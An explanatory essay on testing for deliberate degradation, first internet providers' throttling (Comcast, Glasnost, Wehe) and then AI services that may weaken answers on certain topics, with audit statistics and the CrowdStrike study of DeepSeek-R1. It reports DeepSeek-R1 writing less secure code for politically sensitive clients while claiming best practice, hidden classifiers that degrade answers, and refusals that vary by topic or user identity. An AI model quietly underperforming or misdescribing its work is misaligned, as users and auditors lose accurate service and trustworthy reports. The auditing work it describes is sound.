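Researchers studying throttling, an internet provider's deliberate slowing of some traffic, needed the kind of control that Du's experiment lacked, because downloads can be slow for many other reasons and customers can't inspect the provider's equipment. Between 2007 and 2023, they built a series of tests that could distinguish slowing aimed at particular content from ordinary congestion.

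### Comcast and BitTorrent

Early in 2007, Robb Topolski, a former software quality engineer at Intel, had trouble uploading files from his home in Oregon with file-sharing programs, which let people download files directly from one another's computers. His internet provider was Comcast, the second largest in the United States. In August he began to see other Comcast customers report the same problem on an internet forum, as Svensson (2007) recounts in *Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic*, the Associated Press story that brought Comcast's blocking to wide attention.

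Topolski ran a packet sniffer, a program that records the packets of data a computer sends and receives. He found unexpected reset packets, which tell a computer to close a connection. Computers routinely send these when something goes wrong, so a log from one computer could not show who had sent them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested for interference by recording both ends of a connection. In a white paper for the group, Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007) describe trying to share a public-domain book over BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing system. Each computer received several reset packets that appeared to come from the other, but neither had sent any, so something between them was forging the packets. They repeated the test with Comcast accounts in California and Oregon and with connections from other providers. In more than a dozen tests, they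 saw interference only with connections coming in to Comcast customers.

An Associated Press reporter tried to download the King James Bible over BitTorrent from two computers with Comcast connections, one in the Philadelphia area and one in the San Francisco area. Fox News' *Comcast blocks Bible from being uploaded* reports that the transfer failed in two of three tries and started after a ten-minute delay in the other. The investigators did not need a large sample because the connection resets were direct evidence of interference, though three tries would be a poor basis for a claim about average speed.

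Techdirt's *Associated Press Confirms That Comcast Blocks Some BitTorrent Traffic* (2007) quotes Comcast's denial from August, when the company said that it "doesn't actively look at the applications or content that its customers download". Comcast also told the EFF that it did not target any application. After the Associated Press tests, a spokesman said that Comcast did not block "access" to BitTorrent, but he would not explain what he meant by the word. Customers could still download freely, because the interference affected only uploads of complete files.

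A few days later, an executive told the New York Times that Comcast was only delaying some transfers. Princeton CITP's *Comcast and Net Neutrality* quotes the report, in which the executive declined to discuss the technology because spammers might exploit the details. He also said file-sharing software retries automatically, so users might not know that Comcast was interfering. Eckersley and colleagues accepted the word "delaying" only for special cases, such as when someone outside Comcast's network could also supply the file.

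Comcast said it was managing congestion caused by heavy users. The EFF tested this explanation and found that a single 500-kilobyte file triggered the resets after the connection had been idle for a day, with the same pattern after the user had uploaded about 500 megabytes. A system aimed at heavy users should have treated the two cases differently. This is evidence that Comcast's explanation was incomplete, but it doesn't establish another motive. Competition could have provided one, since some companies were using BitTorrent to sell films in competition with cable television.

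The interference also affected people who were not sharing files. Credible reports described forged resets in Lotus Notes, a program that businesses used for email and calendars, and Comcast reportedly fixed this after it became public. Topolski accepted that Comcast could slow traffic that hurt other customers, but he objected that "there's no way to report any problems with it" because the company did not admit the practice.

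### Glasnost's matched flows

*Glasnost* (Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues, 2010) found that by 2009 outright blocking of BitTorrent had become rare and milder interference was much more common. A provider that only slows some packets leaves no forged messages behind, so the researchers had to measure speed, which also varies for many other reasons.

Glasnost was a web page that anyone could use. It loaded a small program into the browser, which then exchanged two flows of data with a research server. The first contained real BitTorrent messages. The second had packets of the same sizes in the same order, but they contained random bytes. If the provider's equipment identified BitTorrent by reading packet contents and then slowed it, only the first flow would be slowed. This is a paired test, which compares two inputs that differ only in the feature suspected of triggering worse treatment.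 Another pair had the same contents but different ports. A port is a number in each packet that often indicates which program the packet belongs to.

Other traffic on the line was the main source of error. In one case, two identical flows run one after the other differed in speed by a factor of three. Running them at the same time was worse, because they competed with each other.

The team ran each flow five times for a minute and discarded the test if the median speed was more than 20% below the maximum, a sign of an unreliable connection. In the remaining tests, they compared the fastest run of each kind of flow, because other traffic can slow a flow but can't speed it up. If the two speeds differed by more than 20%, they reported traffic differentiation, which is any difference in how a network treats traffic according to its type, source or content. In 302 tests from providers known to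 treat BitTorrent normally, this threshold gave a false positive rate of just under 0.6%.

The full test, which checked both ports and contents, took 20 minutes, and only 40% of users stayed to the end. More than 80% finished a six-minute version, but it included only two short runs of each flow. When the team cut their long recordings down to that length, about a quarter of the usable tests became too noisy. The short test also reported differentiation in 2.8% of cases where the long one had found none. Raising the required gap from 20% to 50% reduced that rate to 0.7%. The team accepted that the tool would then miss a provider that slowed BitTorrent by only a third.

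At that rate, a thousand tests on networks that treated all traffic alike would produce about seven false positives. Glasnost reported differentiation in about 10% of tests, or a hundred in a thousand, so errors could explain only a small part of the total. Between March 2008 and September 2009, 368,815 people on 5,846 providers' networks used Glasnost. Dischinger and colleagues did not conclude that 10% of all internet users were affected, because people who suspected their provider of throttling were more likely to run the test.

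The researchers also looked at 140 providers with at least 100 tests each in early 2009. Among the 30 that slowed BitTorrent for the largest share of users, the median provider slowed it for 21% of the users tested. The other users may have been on different equipment, used less data, or run the test at a quieter time. A test that found no slowing for one customer therefore didn't show that the provider treated other customers the same way.

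Sometimes the tests revealed more than the provider had disclosed. The German company Kabel Deutschland had a known policy of slowing file sharing between 6 p.m. and midnight. Glasnost confirmed this, and also found that the company's equipment slowed web, email and remote-login traffic that used a port associated with file sharing, mistaking it for file sharing.

Glasnost's control, a flow of random data, could itself be throttled. In 2015, Molavi Kakhki, Razaghpanah and colleagues tested two commercial traffic-shaping devices of the kind that providers install (*Identifying Traffic Differentiation in Mobile Networks*). One treated random data on high-numbered ports as file sharing. A provider using that device could have slowed both of Glasnost's flows, and comparing them would have shown no difference.

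Glasnost sent data as fast as the line allowed, so it could also flag a speed limit too high to affect the application being tested. Sending at full speed suited tests of BitTorrent, which tries to use all the available capacity, but not tests of video calls. MPI-SWS, the research institute behind Glasnost, lists the tool as unavailable since February 2017. It relied on Java applets, an old way of running programs in a browser.

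### NANO and the problem of comparison groups

Glasnost sent traffic made for the test, so a provider could also cheat by recognising that traffic and giving it priority. Tariq, Motiwala and colleagues (2009) raised this objection to all such active tests in *Detecting network neutrality violations with causal inference*. Their system, NANO, instead collected performance data from people's ordinary internet use.

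This made the comparison much harder, because ordinary traffic doesn't come in matched pairs. An earlier report, Tariq, Motiwala and Feamster's *NANO* (2008), explains that many kinds of discrimination resemble routine failures or misconfigured equipment. Customers of different providers may also live in different places, own different devices and go online at different times. These differences are confounders if they affect speed.

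Suppose a video service runs at 4 megabits per second (Mbps) in the evening and 10 Mbps during the day on every provider. If 80% of the measurements from provider A come from the evening, its average is 5.2 Mbps. If the other providers' measurements are evenly split between evening and day, their average is 7 Mbps. A appears to be throttling the service, even though it treats the service the same way the others do.

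The remedy is to stratify, which means sorting the measurements into groups that are alike in the confounders and comparing providers only within each group. With Y for speed and s for a group, the adjusted difference is:

Σ P(s) · [E(Y | provider A, s) − E(Y | other providers, s)]

Here P(s) is the weight given to each group, and E is the average. In the example, the evening and daytime differences are both zero, so the apparent discrimination disappears. If A's customers got 3 Mbps in the evening while everyone else got 4, a difference would remain after the adjustment.

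The method can adjust only for what researchers have recorded. If A's customers also had older equipment and nobody recorded that, A would still appear to be throttling traffic. NANO also needed data from many users, as Dischinger and colleagues pointed out, whereas one person could run Glasnost and get an answer in minutes. NANO's advantage was that it measured users' ordinary traffic, so a provider could not easily give test traffic special treatment.

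### Recording an app and playing it back

Molavi Kakhki and colleagues went back to matched pairs but used real applications. Their method had four steps:

1. Record the packets that an app, such as YouTube, exchanges with its servers.
2. Turn the recording into a script that preserves the contents, order and timing of the packets.
3. Replay the script between a user's phone and a research server, once openly and once through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the contents.
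4. Compare the speeds of the two replays.

A replay from a research server can fool a provider even though the data no longer comes from YouTube. To find out why, the team repeatedly replayed a YouTube recording through a commercial device, changing one feature each time. Changing the server's address made no difference. The device relied on the start of the first packet and on the word "youtube" inside it, and when the team replaced that word throughout the packet, the device treated the recording as ordinary web traffic. Encryption didn't always prevent recognition, because the opening messages of an encrypted connection usually included the site's name in readable form.

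Preserving the timing avoided the problem Glasnost had with speed limits that an app would never reach. In the laboratory, with little packet loss, the team's statistical test was right every time for four apps when the limit was either below the app's average speed or above its peak. With heavy packet loss, the test was still right more than 70% of the time.

The team then released an Android app, collected 4,786 replays and found differentiation on three American mobile networks. BlackWireless slowed YouTube by 60%, and Simple Mobile slowed it by 36%. On the third network, H2O, web traffic with random contents ran faster than both the open replays and the VPN. A researcher who used only the VPN as a control could have missed this difference, because H2O appeared to treat the open replays and the VPN traffic equally badly. *BingeOn Under the Microscope*, a study of T-Mobile's Binge On video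 programme, used both kinds of control. When Molavi Kakhki and colleagues repeated their tests in August 2015, two months after new federal rules took effect, the differences had disappeared.

### How Wehe decides

The later app, Wehe, replaced the VPN with a simpler control. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) describes inverting every bit of the recording, swapping 0s and 1s. The sizes and timing stay the same, but the provider's equipment can no longer find the name of the service. Inverted data also avoided some of the special treatment that random bytes had triggered.

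Wehe divides the recording's length into 100 intervals and measures the throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, in each. This gives at least 100 measurements for the original and 100 for the inverted version. It compares them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of the original's measurements at or below speed x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the inverted version. If 95% of the original's measurements are at or below 2 Mbps but only 20% of the inverted version's are, D is at least 0.75. With 100 measurements on each side, a D of about 0.19 or more is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

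That is too easy to reach by chance, because the standard calculation assumes independent measurements, and speeds at successive moments of one download are not independent. D also doesn't measure how far apart the speeds are. If one version always ran at 5 Mbps and the other at 5.1, D would be 1, though no user would notice the difference.

Wehe therefore also requires that the average speeds differ by at least 10% and that the test give the same result on at least 95% of random subsamples. If the first pair of replays meets these conditions, Wehe runs a second pair and reports differentiation only if that pair agrees. Li and colleagues also randomised which version went first, in case the network treated the second replay differently because of the first.

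An earlier design used three pairs for every app, but testing all the apps took 16 minutes and users complained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer pairs might cause more errors in individual results, so they pooled all tests of the same app on the same provider's network. A weak signal or a busy hour might spoil one person's comparison, but over many tests such problems should affect both versions about equally.

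Pooling results also revealed the speed limits that providers had set, because fixed-rate throttling makes many results cluster at one speed. On Sprint's network, YouTube replays clustered near 2 and 10 Mbps, while the inverted versions clustered only near 10 Mbps. The team concluded that 10 Mbps was a general feature of the network and 2 Mbps was the limit on YouTube.

To check the pooled results, the team bought SIM cards from the four largest American mobile carriers and ran each test ten times. Every case of throttling in the laboratory also appeared in the volunteers' data. This agreement supports the volunteers' data more than it supports the replay method, because both sets of results depended on that method. Tests with the real video apps gave more independent support. YouTube generally streamed faster and at higher resolution when a VPN hid the contents of the traffic, and so did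 Netflix, except on Sprint.

### What Wehe found about video

Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 people ran 1,045,413 tests on 2,735 providers' networks. Only 144 providers had enough data for the pooled analysis. Li and colleagues found that 30 of these, in seven countries, throttled traffic to a fixed rate. Nearly all of the throttling affected video, most often limiting it to 1.5 Mbps, and most of it was on mobile networks. The researchers detected no throttling on Comcast's broadband network or on the network of any French provider.

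| Provider | Limit detected | Tests | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon (US) | 2 or 4 Mbps | 69,016 | The two limits probably belonged to different plans |
| AT&T (US) | 1.5 Mbps | 46,013 | The limit applied to each connection separately |
| T-Mobile (US) | 1.5 Mbps | 39,820 | Netflix ran at full speed for the first 7 megabytes, but YouTube was slow from the start |
| Sprint (US) | 2 Mbps | 35,295 | In January 2018, the limit affected only 4.8% of YouTube tests |
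| Etisalat (UAE), mobile | 0 Mbps | 73 | Etisalat blocked Skype video calls |

Providers had defended throttling as a way to prevent overload at busy times. If that were the reason, throttling should have been more common during the day than overnight. Li and colleagues compared the two periods for 71 combinations of provider and app, and in 60 they found no effect of the time of day. Four others had too few tests. In the remaining seven, throttling appeared less often during busy hours, probably because the network was sometimes already slower than the throttling limit. This is evidence that providers weren't throttling to relieve congestion at particular hours, although they might still have wanted to reduce their total traffic.

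Throttling is harder to explain as traffic management when a provider treats competing services differently. Li and colleagues detected throttling of YouTube in 25 cases and of Vimeo in only three. In early 2018, they also found strong evidence that Sprint was slowing Skype video calls. When they asked Sprint about it that October, a spokesperson said the company "does not single out Skype or any individual content provider". The Skype tests had stopped showing a difference by then, so the statement may have been true of Skype at the time. In laboratory tests in 2019, the team still found Sprint slowing particular video services.

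A blurry picture was not good evidence of throttling, because Amazon's and Netflix's apps limited mobile data use by default and so streamed video at lower resolutions than the network could support. Amazon's app ran no faster through a VPN until the researchers changed its data setting.

### Finding the responsible network

Internet traffic often crosses several companies' networks, so a difference measured between its two ends doesn't show which company caused it. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues generally attributed such differences to the customer's provider, because they expected the networks in the middle to have little reason to discriminate. This assumption is plausible, but a regulator may need stronger evidence.

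One theoretical approach is to look for contradictions between measurements. A neutral link treats all traffic alike, so a single figure should describe its performance. If two kinds of traffic cross the same links, and one loses 1% of its packets while the other consistently loses 10%, no single set of figures for those links can explain both results. In *Network Neutrality Inference*, Zhang, Mara and Argyraki prove under what conditions such contradictions reveal discrimination and locate it on particular links.

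*Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) introduces WeHeY, an extension of Wehe that replays a recording from two servers at once. It chooses servers whose routes to the phone meet only inside the network of the customer's provider. If that provider limits the customer's video to 1.5 Mbps in total, the two replays share the limit and together receive about 1.5 Mbps. If each route had its own 1.5 Mbps limit before they met, the total would be about 3 Mbps.

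The team tried this about 50 times on each of five American mobile networks that openly limited video on some plans. On four networks, WeHeY traced the throttling to the provider in 90% to 98% of tests. On the fifth, it succeeded in only 16%. That provider seemed to start throttling after a delay that depended on how fast data was arriving. In one example, the limit took effect after 22 seconds with one replay but after 5 seconds with two, so the totals didn't match.

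If many customers share one limit, their traffic also affects the speeds, so WeHeY instead checks whether packet losses on the two routes rise and fall together. In simulations, this method wrongly identified the provider as the source of throttling about 5% of the time or less, even under difficult conditions. The team could not test it on a real network because they knew of no provider that admitted to throttling in this way. WeHeY also cannot locate a limit that applies to each connection separately, or one that delays packets without losing any.

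### What a repeated gap can establish

The paired tests work because the network must deliver the same number of bytes on the same schedule in both cases, and the original is no harder to carry than the inverted copy. (Two different questions put to an AI assistant may not be equally hard.) If a network treats both versions alike, the original should be slower in about half of the pairs, and the chance that it is slower in all of ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. Congestion can explain a single gap in speed but is a poor explanation for repeated gaps in the same direction.

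This reasoning holds only if the provider's equipment recognises the original but not the control. According to *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* (2021), the bit-reversed replay should be "not detectable" by equipment that classifies traffic by content. If a recording goes out of date, the provider may slow the real app but not the replay. Li and colleagues had to make a new recording in January 2019, after Amazon changed how it delivered video.

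Wehe also can't detect slowing that depends on the server's address, the amount of data, or a crowded connection to another network, because it affects the original replay and its inverted copy equally. Newer encryption may worsen this problem. It hides the names of sites, so providers could try to recognise video from the size and timing of its packets instead. Li and colleagues expected their approach to keep working because the replays preserve those patterns. But the inverted copy preserves them too, and elsewhere they acknowledge that they would need another control that doesn't resemble any app's traffic.

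Providers might also recognise the tests. Dischinger and colleagues published their server software so that anyone could run a test server, which made it harder for a provider to give every test server special treatment. They acknowledged that a determined provider could keep an up-to-date list of the servers, but doubted that many would take the risk, because exposure would bring regulatory scrutiny and damage their reputations. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues suggested disguising the tests by using different servers and ports. Neither measure rules out evasion, so a test that finds no throttling is weaker evidence than a repeated gap.

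The volunteers who ran Wehe's tests were not a representative sample. More than 60% of the tests came from the United States, and 77,000 came on a single day after a news article about the app. Customers of low-cost carriers were underrepresented. The finding that 30 of 144 providers throttled some traffic therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the world's providers did. The finding also describes 2018, and some policies changed during that year.

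Even a correct result doesn't explain why traffic was treated differently. In nine other cases, Li and colleagues found a difference between the two versions but no fixed limit, and couldn't identify the cause. Verizon's limits probably reflected plans that advertised different video resolutions. Some carriers let customers pay more for full speed or switch the limit off. Wehe can't look up a customer's plan, so it can't distinguish a secret policy from a video limit in the customer's contract.

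## Testing whether answers get worse on particular topics

A question put to an AI assistant has no equivalent of Wehe's inverted copy. The engineer's question about a stalled training program may be harder than one about a stalled web server, in which case even an honest service would do worse on it. An auditor who only compares the two topics on one service therefore can't separate the difficulty of the topic from any deliberate weakening.

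### Subtracting the difficulty of the topic

To separate the two, the auditor can give the same tasks to a reference model, one with no known restriction on the suspect topic. Let Q be the average quality of the answers, A the audited service and R the reference model. The estimate of topic-specific weakening is:

Δ = [Q(A, neutral) − Q(A, suspect)] − [Q(R, neutral) − Q(R, suspect)]

The first bracket is the audited service's drop in quality from the neutral topic to the suspect one. The second is the reference model's drop on the same tasks. With invented numbers:

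| | Neutral tasks solved | Suspect tasks solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited service | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Reference model | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Here Δ is 8 points. The suspect tasks seem to be about 10 points harder for anyone, and the audited service loses another 8.

This assumes that, without any intervention, both models would have lost the same amount. Models have different strengths, so one reference model is rarely enough. A loss of 18 points stands out if five unrestricted models all lose between 8 and 12, but not if their losses range from 3 to 20. The assumption is also doubtful when one model solves nearly everything, because its score on the easier, neutral tasks can't be much higher than its score on the others. The auditor should therefore choose tasks that every model in the comparison sometimes fails.

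The best comparison is with the same model without the safeguard, which for Fable 5 would be Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. An auditor would look for this pattern, but only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, so most outsiders would have to compare Fable 5 with other companies' models or with an openly available model run on their own computers.

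A positive Δ means the service is unusually weak on the topic, whatever the reason. For example, the training-time limit in Fable 5.2 should produce a positive Δ on kernel optimisation.

### Choosing and grading the tasks

The simplest way to make a pair of test prompts is to keep the task and change an irrelevant detail, such as the kind of organisation that wants the code, so that both versions are equally hard. This only works if mentioning the subject is enough to trigger the safeguard. Anthropic aimed its classifier at requests to develop frontier models, so a passing mention of AI in a question about sorting a list might not trigger it.

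For a safeguard like that, the auditor needs real tasks on the topic and neutral tasks that require much the same reasoning. For example, the auditor could take a fault that makes processors wait on one another for data and plant it in both a program that trains a language model and one that simulates the weather. The match is imperfect because models may have seen more code of one kind than the other, so the auditor still needs the reference model.

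The tasks should have answers that anyone can check, such as finding a planted bug or writing code that must pass a set of tests. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn conversations in which a program computed the exact answer at every turn, and adjusted the difficulty for each model. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, while the consistency and coherence of the answers fell far less. A grader who judged only how sensible the answers sounded could have missed most of the decline. The experiment is also a reason to start a new conversation for every audit prompt, because a long history can lower accuracy even when no safeguard is degrading the answers.

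The neutral and suspect versions of a prompt should be equally well written. In tests across several programming languages, *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write code with security flaws more often when a request is less clear or complete. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), poorly organised prompts tended to get poorly organised answers. If an auditor writes the neutral prompts carefully and the suspect ones hastily, the test will partly measure that difference in writing.

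Added text can also affect answers regardless of its content. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming problems with a description of the developer, which varied across 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a prompt without a description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by 1.54 percentage points on average, while GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose with every description, by 3.4% to 5.7%. Because all 18 descriptions improved GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, the improvement probably has more to do with the presence of a description than with the developer's nationality. The neutral prompt in an audit should therefore include a harmless detail as long as the one being tested.

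Since answers vary at random, the auditor should run each prompt several times, but adding new tasks usually gives more information than repeating old ones. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, running 50 tasks five times each gives 250 answers, but these are only as informative about average accuracy as about 83 independent answers (250 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The auditor should also mix neutral and suspect prompts in random order, so that a busy hour or a software update affects both kinds.

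If people or another AI model grade the answers, nothing they see should show which service or condition each answer came from. That may require removing names and comments that reveal the topic.

Finally, the auditor should choose the tasks, the measure of quality and the number of prompts before seeing any results. An auditor who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which some topic looks bad. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their audit for padded answers. They compared each question with a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning, used 160 questions to decide how large a change would count as suspicious, and then applied that threshold to a different set.

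### Counting the pairs that disagree

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, explain how to decide whether a drop is real. They wanted to find out whether cheaper ways of running a model had harmed it, so they gave the original and the altered version the same questions. They adapted a 1947 test by the statistician McNemar that looks only at questions where the two versions disagree:

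- b is the number of questions that the original answers correctly and the altered version gets wrong.
- c is the number of questions that the original gets wrong and the altered version answers correctly.

Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, so the number of disagreements in which the altered version is wrong follows a binomial distribution, with one toss per disagreement and a probability of 1/2. Suppose the altered version is wrong in 21 of 30 disagreements. A fair coin gives 21 or more heads in 30 tosses about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline.

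The direction in which answers change matters more than the number that change. When Kübler and colleagues reran an identical model, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and other harmless changes, such as using different chips, raised this to as much as 2.8%. Two lower-precision versions of the model each switched about 9% of answers. The gains and losses cancelled out in one version, but accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points over 25,282 questions in the other, which works out to about 1,240 answers that went from right to wrong and 1,040 that went from wrong to right. If that version were as accurate as the original, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 60,000 tries.

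To check particular topics, an auditor can use the same test, with b as the number of pairs in which the service solves the neutral version but fails the suspect one, and c as the number in which it does the reverse. This is fair if the two versions differ only in an irrelevant detail. If the suspect tasks might really be harder, b could exceed c even on an honest service, so the auditor has to compare the service with the reference model. For each pair, they measure how much each model's score drops from the neutral version to the suspect one, and subtract the reference model's drop from the audited service's. The average of these differences is Δ. They then swap the labels "audited" and "reference" at random, thousands of times, and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as Δ. Kübler and colleagues recommend a similar method, called a permutation test, for any score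 that isn't simply right or wrong.

They also suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to switch between right and wrong. On one test of 12,032 questions, they ran a model ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 questions that it always solved or always failed. Dropping these cut the number of questions by nearly half and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements with a lower-precision version. An auditor could screen tasks this way on the reference model before sending any to the audited service.

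### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose a service solves 80% of neutral tasks and a safeguard lowers this to 72% on equally hard suspect tasks. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (called 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. If the two groups contain unrelated tasks, the number of prompts needed in each is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28] / (0.80 − 0.72)²

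The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula gives 443, so the auditor should plan for about 450 prompts per group, or 900 in all.

Pairing can reduce the number of requests needed. A formula close to the one Kübler and colleagues give for power puts the number of pairs at about 7.84 × p / δ², where p is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the drop in accuracy. If 12% of pairs get worse on the suspect version and 4% get better, p is 0.16, δ is 0.08, and 196 pairs are enough, which takes 392 requests instead of 900. Pairing saves requests because success on one version makes success on the other more likely. Without that correlation, 36.8% of pairs would disagree, and the auditor would again need about 450 pairs. Including a reference model can roughly double the number of pairs needed, because its results also vary randomly.

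These numbers are within reach of a journalist or a small research group, but only if the prompts actually trigger the safeguard. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected of its hidden one in June, the chance that 1,000 random requests include at least one affected request is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1000 ≈ 0.26

So the auditor has a 74% chance of never encountering the safeguard. To have a 95% chance of encountering it, they would need to send about 10,000 requests, and even then they couldn't recognise a single weakened answer among the responses.

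If only some of the auditor's suspect prompts trigger the safeguard, the measured drop shrinks in proportion, and the number of prompts grows with the square of the shrinkage. For the same fall from 80% to 72%, without pairing:

| Share of suspect prompts that get a weakened answer | Accuracy the auditor would measure | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | About 450 |
| Half | 76% | About 1,700 |
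| One in ten | 79.2% | About 40,000 |
| 0.03%, as in random traffic | 79.998% | More than 4 billion |

An auditor should therefore spend most of their effort writing requests that closely match the provider's description of the restricted work, if it has published one. A user who only watches their own conversations would struggle to detect a drop in quality. Even with exact answers, Şenol's automatic monitors could reliably detect only very large drops within a single conversation of 100 turns.

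### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive details

The best-known study of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The researchers changed only the system prompt, which told the model whom it was writing code for. Clients included a financial institution based in Taiwan and an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. The researchers wrote 121 versions of the system prompt and sent every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

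CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when given no added details, and in 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Falun Gong or Uyghurs. In one example, the model wrote sound code for a payment task, but when it was told that the client was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code and still claimed to follow best practice.

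An important strength of the design is that the client's location doesn't affect how hard the code is to write, so an honest, unbiased model should do equally well in both cases.

The published results are harder to assess. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Tom Uren (2025), who writes a security newsletter, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result. He points out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250, and we treat all the answers as independent, a gap of at least 8.2 points in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, we should expect three or four gaps that large from chance alone. But chance wouldn't favour the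 subjects most sensitive in China, and CrowdStrike reports that the significant results included several of those. Pooling all the prompts on each subject would show how strong the pattern is.

An earlier account gave different numbers. In September 2025, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* put the share of flawed standard answers at about 23%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. A model from any country might write worse code for that client, so the result is weak evidence about the role of Chinese politics without a matching test of other models. CrowdStrike did test Western models, and Uren gives one of them a baseline of 16%. But CrowdStrike's November report doesn't include that model's rate for the Tibet prompt, so readers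 can't calculate Δ.

Grading errors could also distort the results. CrowdStrike used a language model as the judge and checked it against a person's scores for 85 answers. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or about eight mistakes in 85. If such mistakes are equally common in every condition, they usually make a real difference look smaller. But the names of websites and organisations can appear in the code, and if they made the judge more likely to label it vulnerable, they could create a difference where none existed. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding these names from the judge.

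Refusals can also distort the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for the Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. If it mainly refused the easier tasks, the remaining answers would look worse even if political details had no effect on quality. An auditor should count refusals separately and compare quality only on tasks that the model attempted in both conditions. Visible fallbacks, where a prompt is passed to another model, should be handled the same way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers found Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark.

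### Attempts to repeat the result

A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, none of which showed a noticeable difference:

1. Two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five runs each, with an AI judge scoring the code from 1 to 5.
2. The same kind of test with a simpler yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the code was open to one particular attack.
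3. Ordinary programming problems, to see whether the model became less capable in general.
4. 282 samples from an existing security test, with a program that scans code for flaws instead of an AI judge.

This is useful evidence against a large and easily reproduced effect, but it doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. At the rates CrowdStrike reported, an auditor would need about 410 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 per group, the chance was about 28%. The tasks also seem to have been very different from CrowdStrike's, because in one experiment the judge considered 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, and a commenter who read the answers agreed. With a baseline that high, the triggers could hardly raise the rate much further. The researcher also noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and that the team had no background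 in security.

### Why intent stayed unproven

Some readers took CrowdStrike's finding as evidence of a plan. FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, said it highlighted "combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. Uren quotes Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who told Politico that it showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

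CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to identify the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained its model to comply, the model may have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and that association may have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek chose the political training but not the insecure code, so this wouldn't be covert degradation.

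The researchers ran the raw weights themselves, which rules out a hidden instruction or filter on DeepSeek's servers but also means we can't learn from their study how DeepSeek's own app behaves. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits DeepSeek's API instead. It compares the answers to requests for comments on 646 politically sensitive issues "in China" with those on 20 harmless issues, where the requests didn't mention China. Some requests produced only an error message, which is an open refusal from the service. The two groups of requests differed in both the issue and the mention of China, so a difference in the quality of the remaining answers would be hard to attribute to either.

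### Answers that change with the user

Models also respond to details about the user that nobody meant to matter. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama model were all less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Haq and Saldías then tested two smaller models themselves and found more refusals when a user said he was Black. Refusals almost disappeared when the prompt used African American or Singaporean dialect instead, so two prompts that imply the same identity can get very different responses.

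An answer can change without getting worse. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), two models changed their answers to more than half of the questions in some applications when the user's apparent identity changed. That is a serious fairness problem, but an auditor would still need correct answers to tell which users got worse service. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that prompting in a stereotypically male or female style didn't affect whether code was correct, but it seemed to affect how concise and maintainable the code was.

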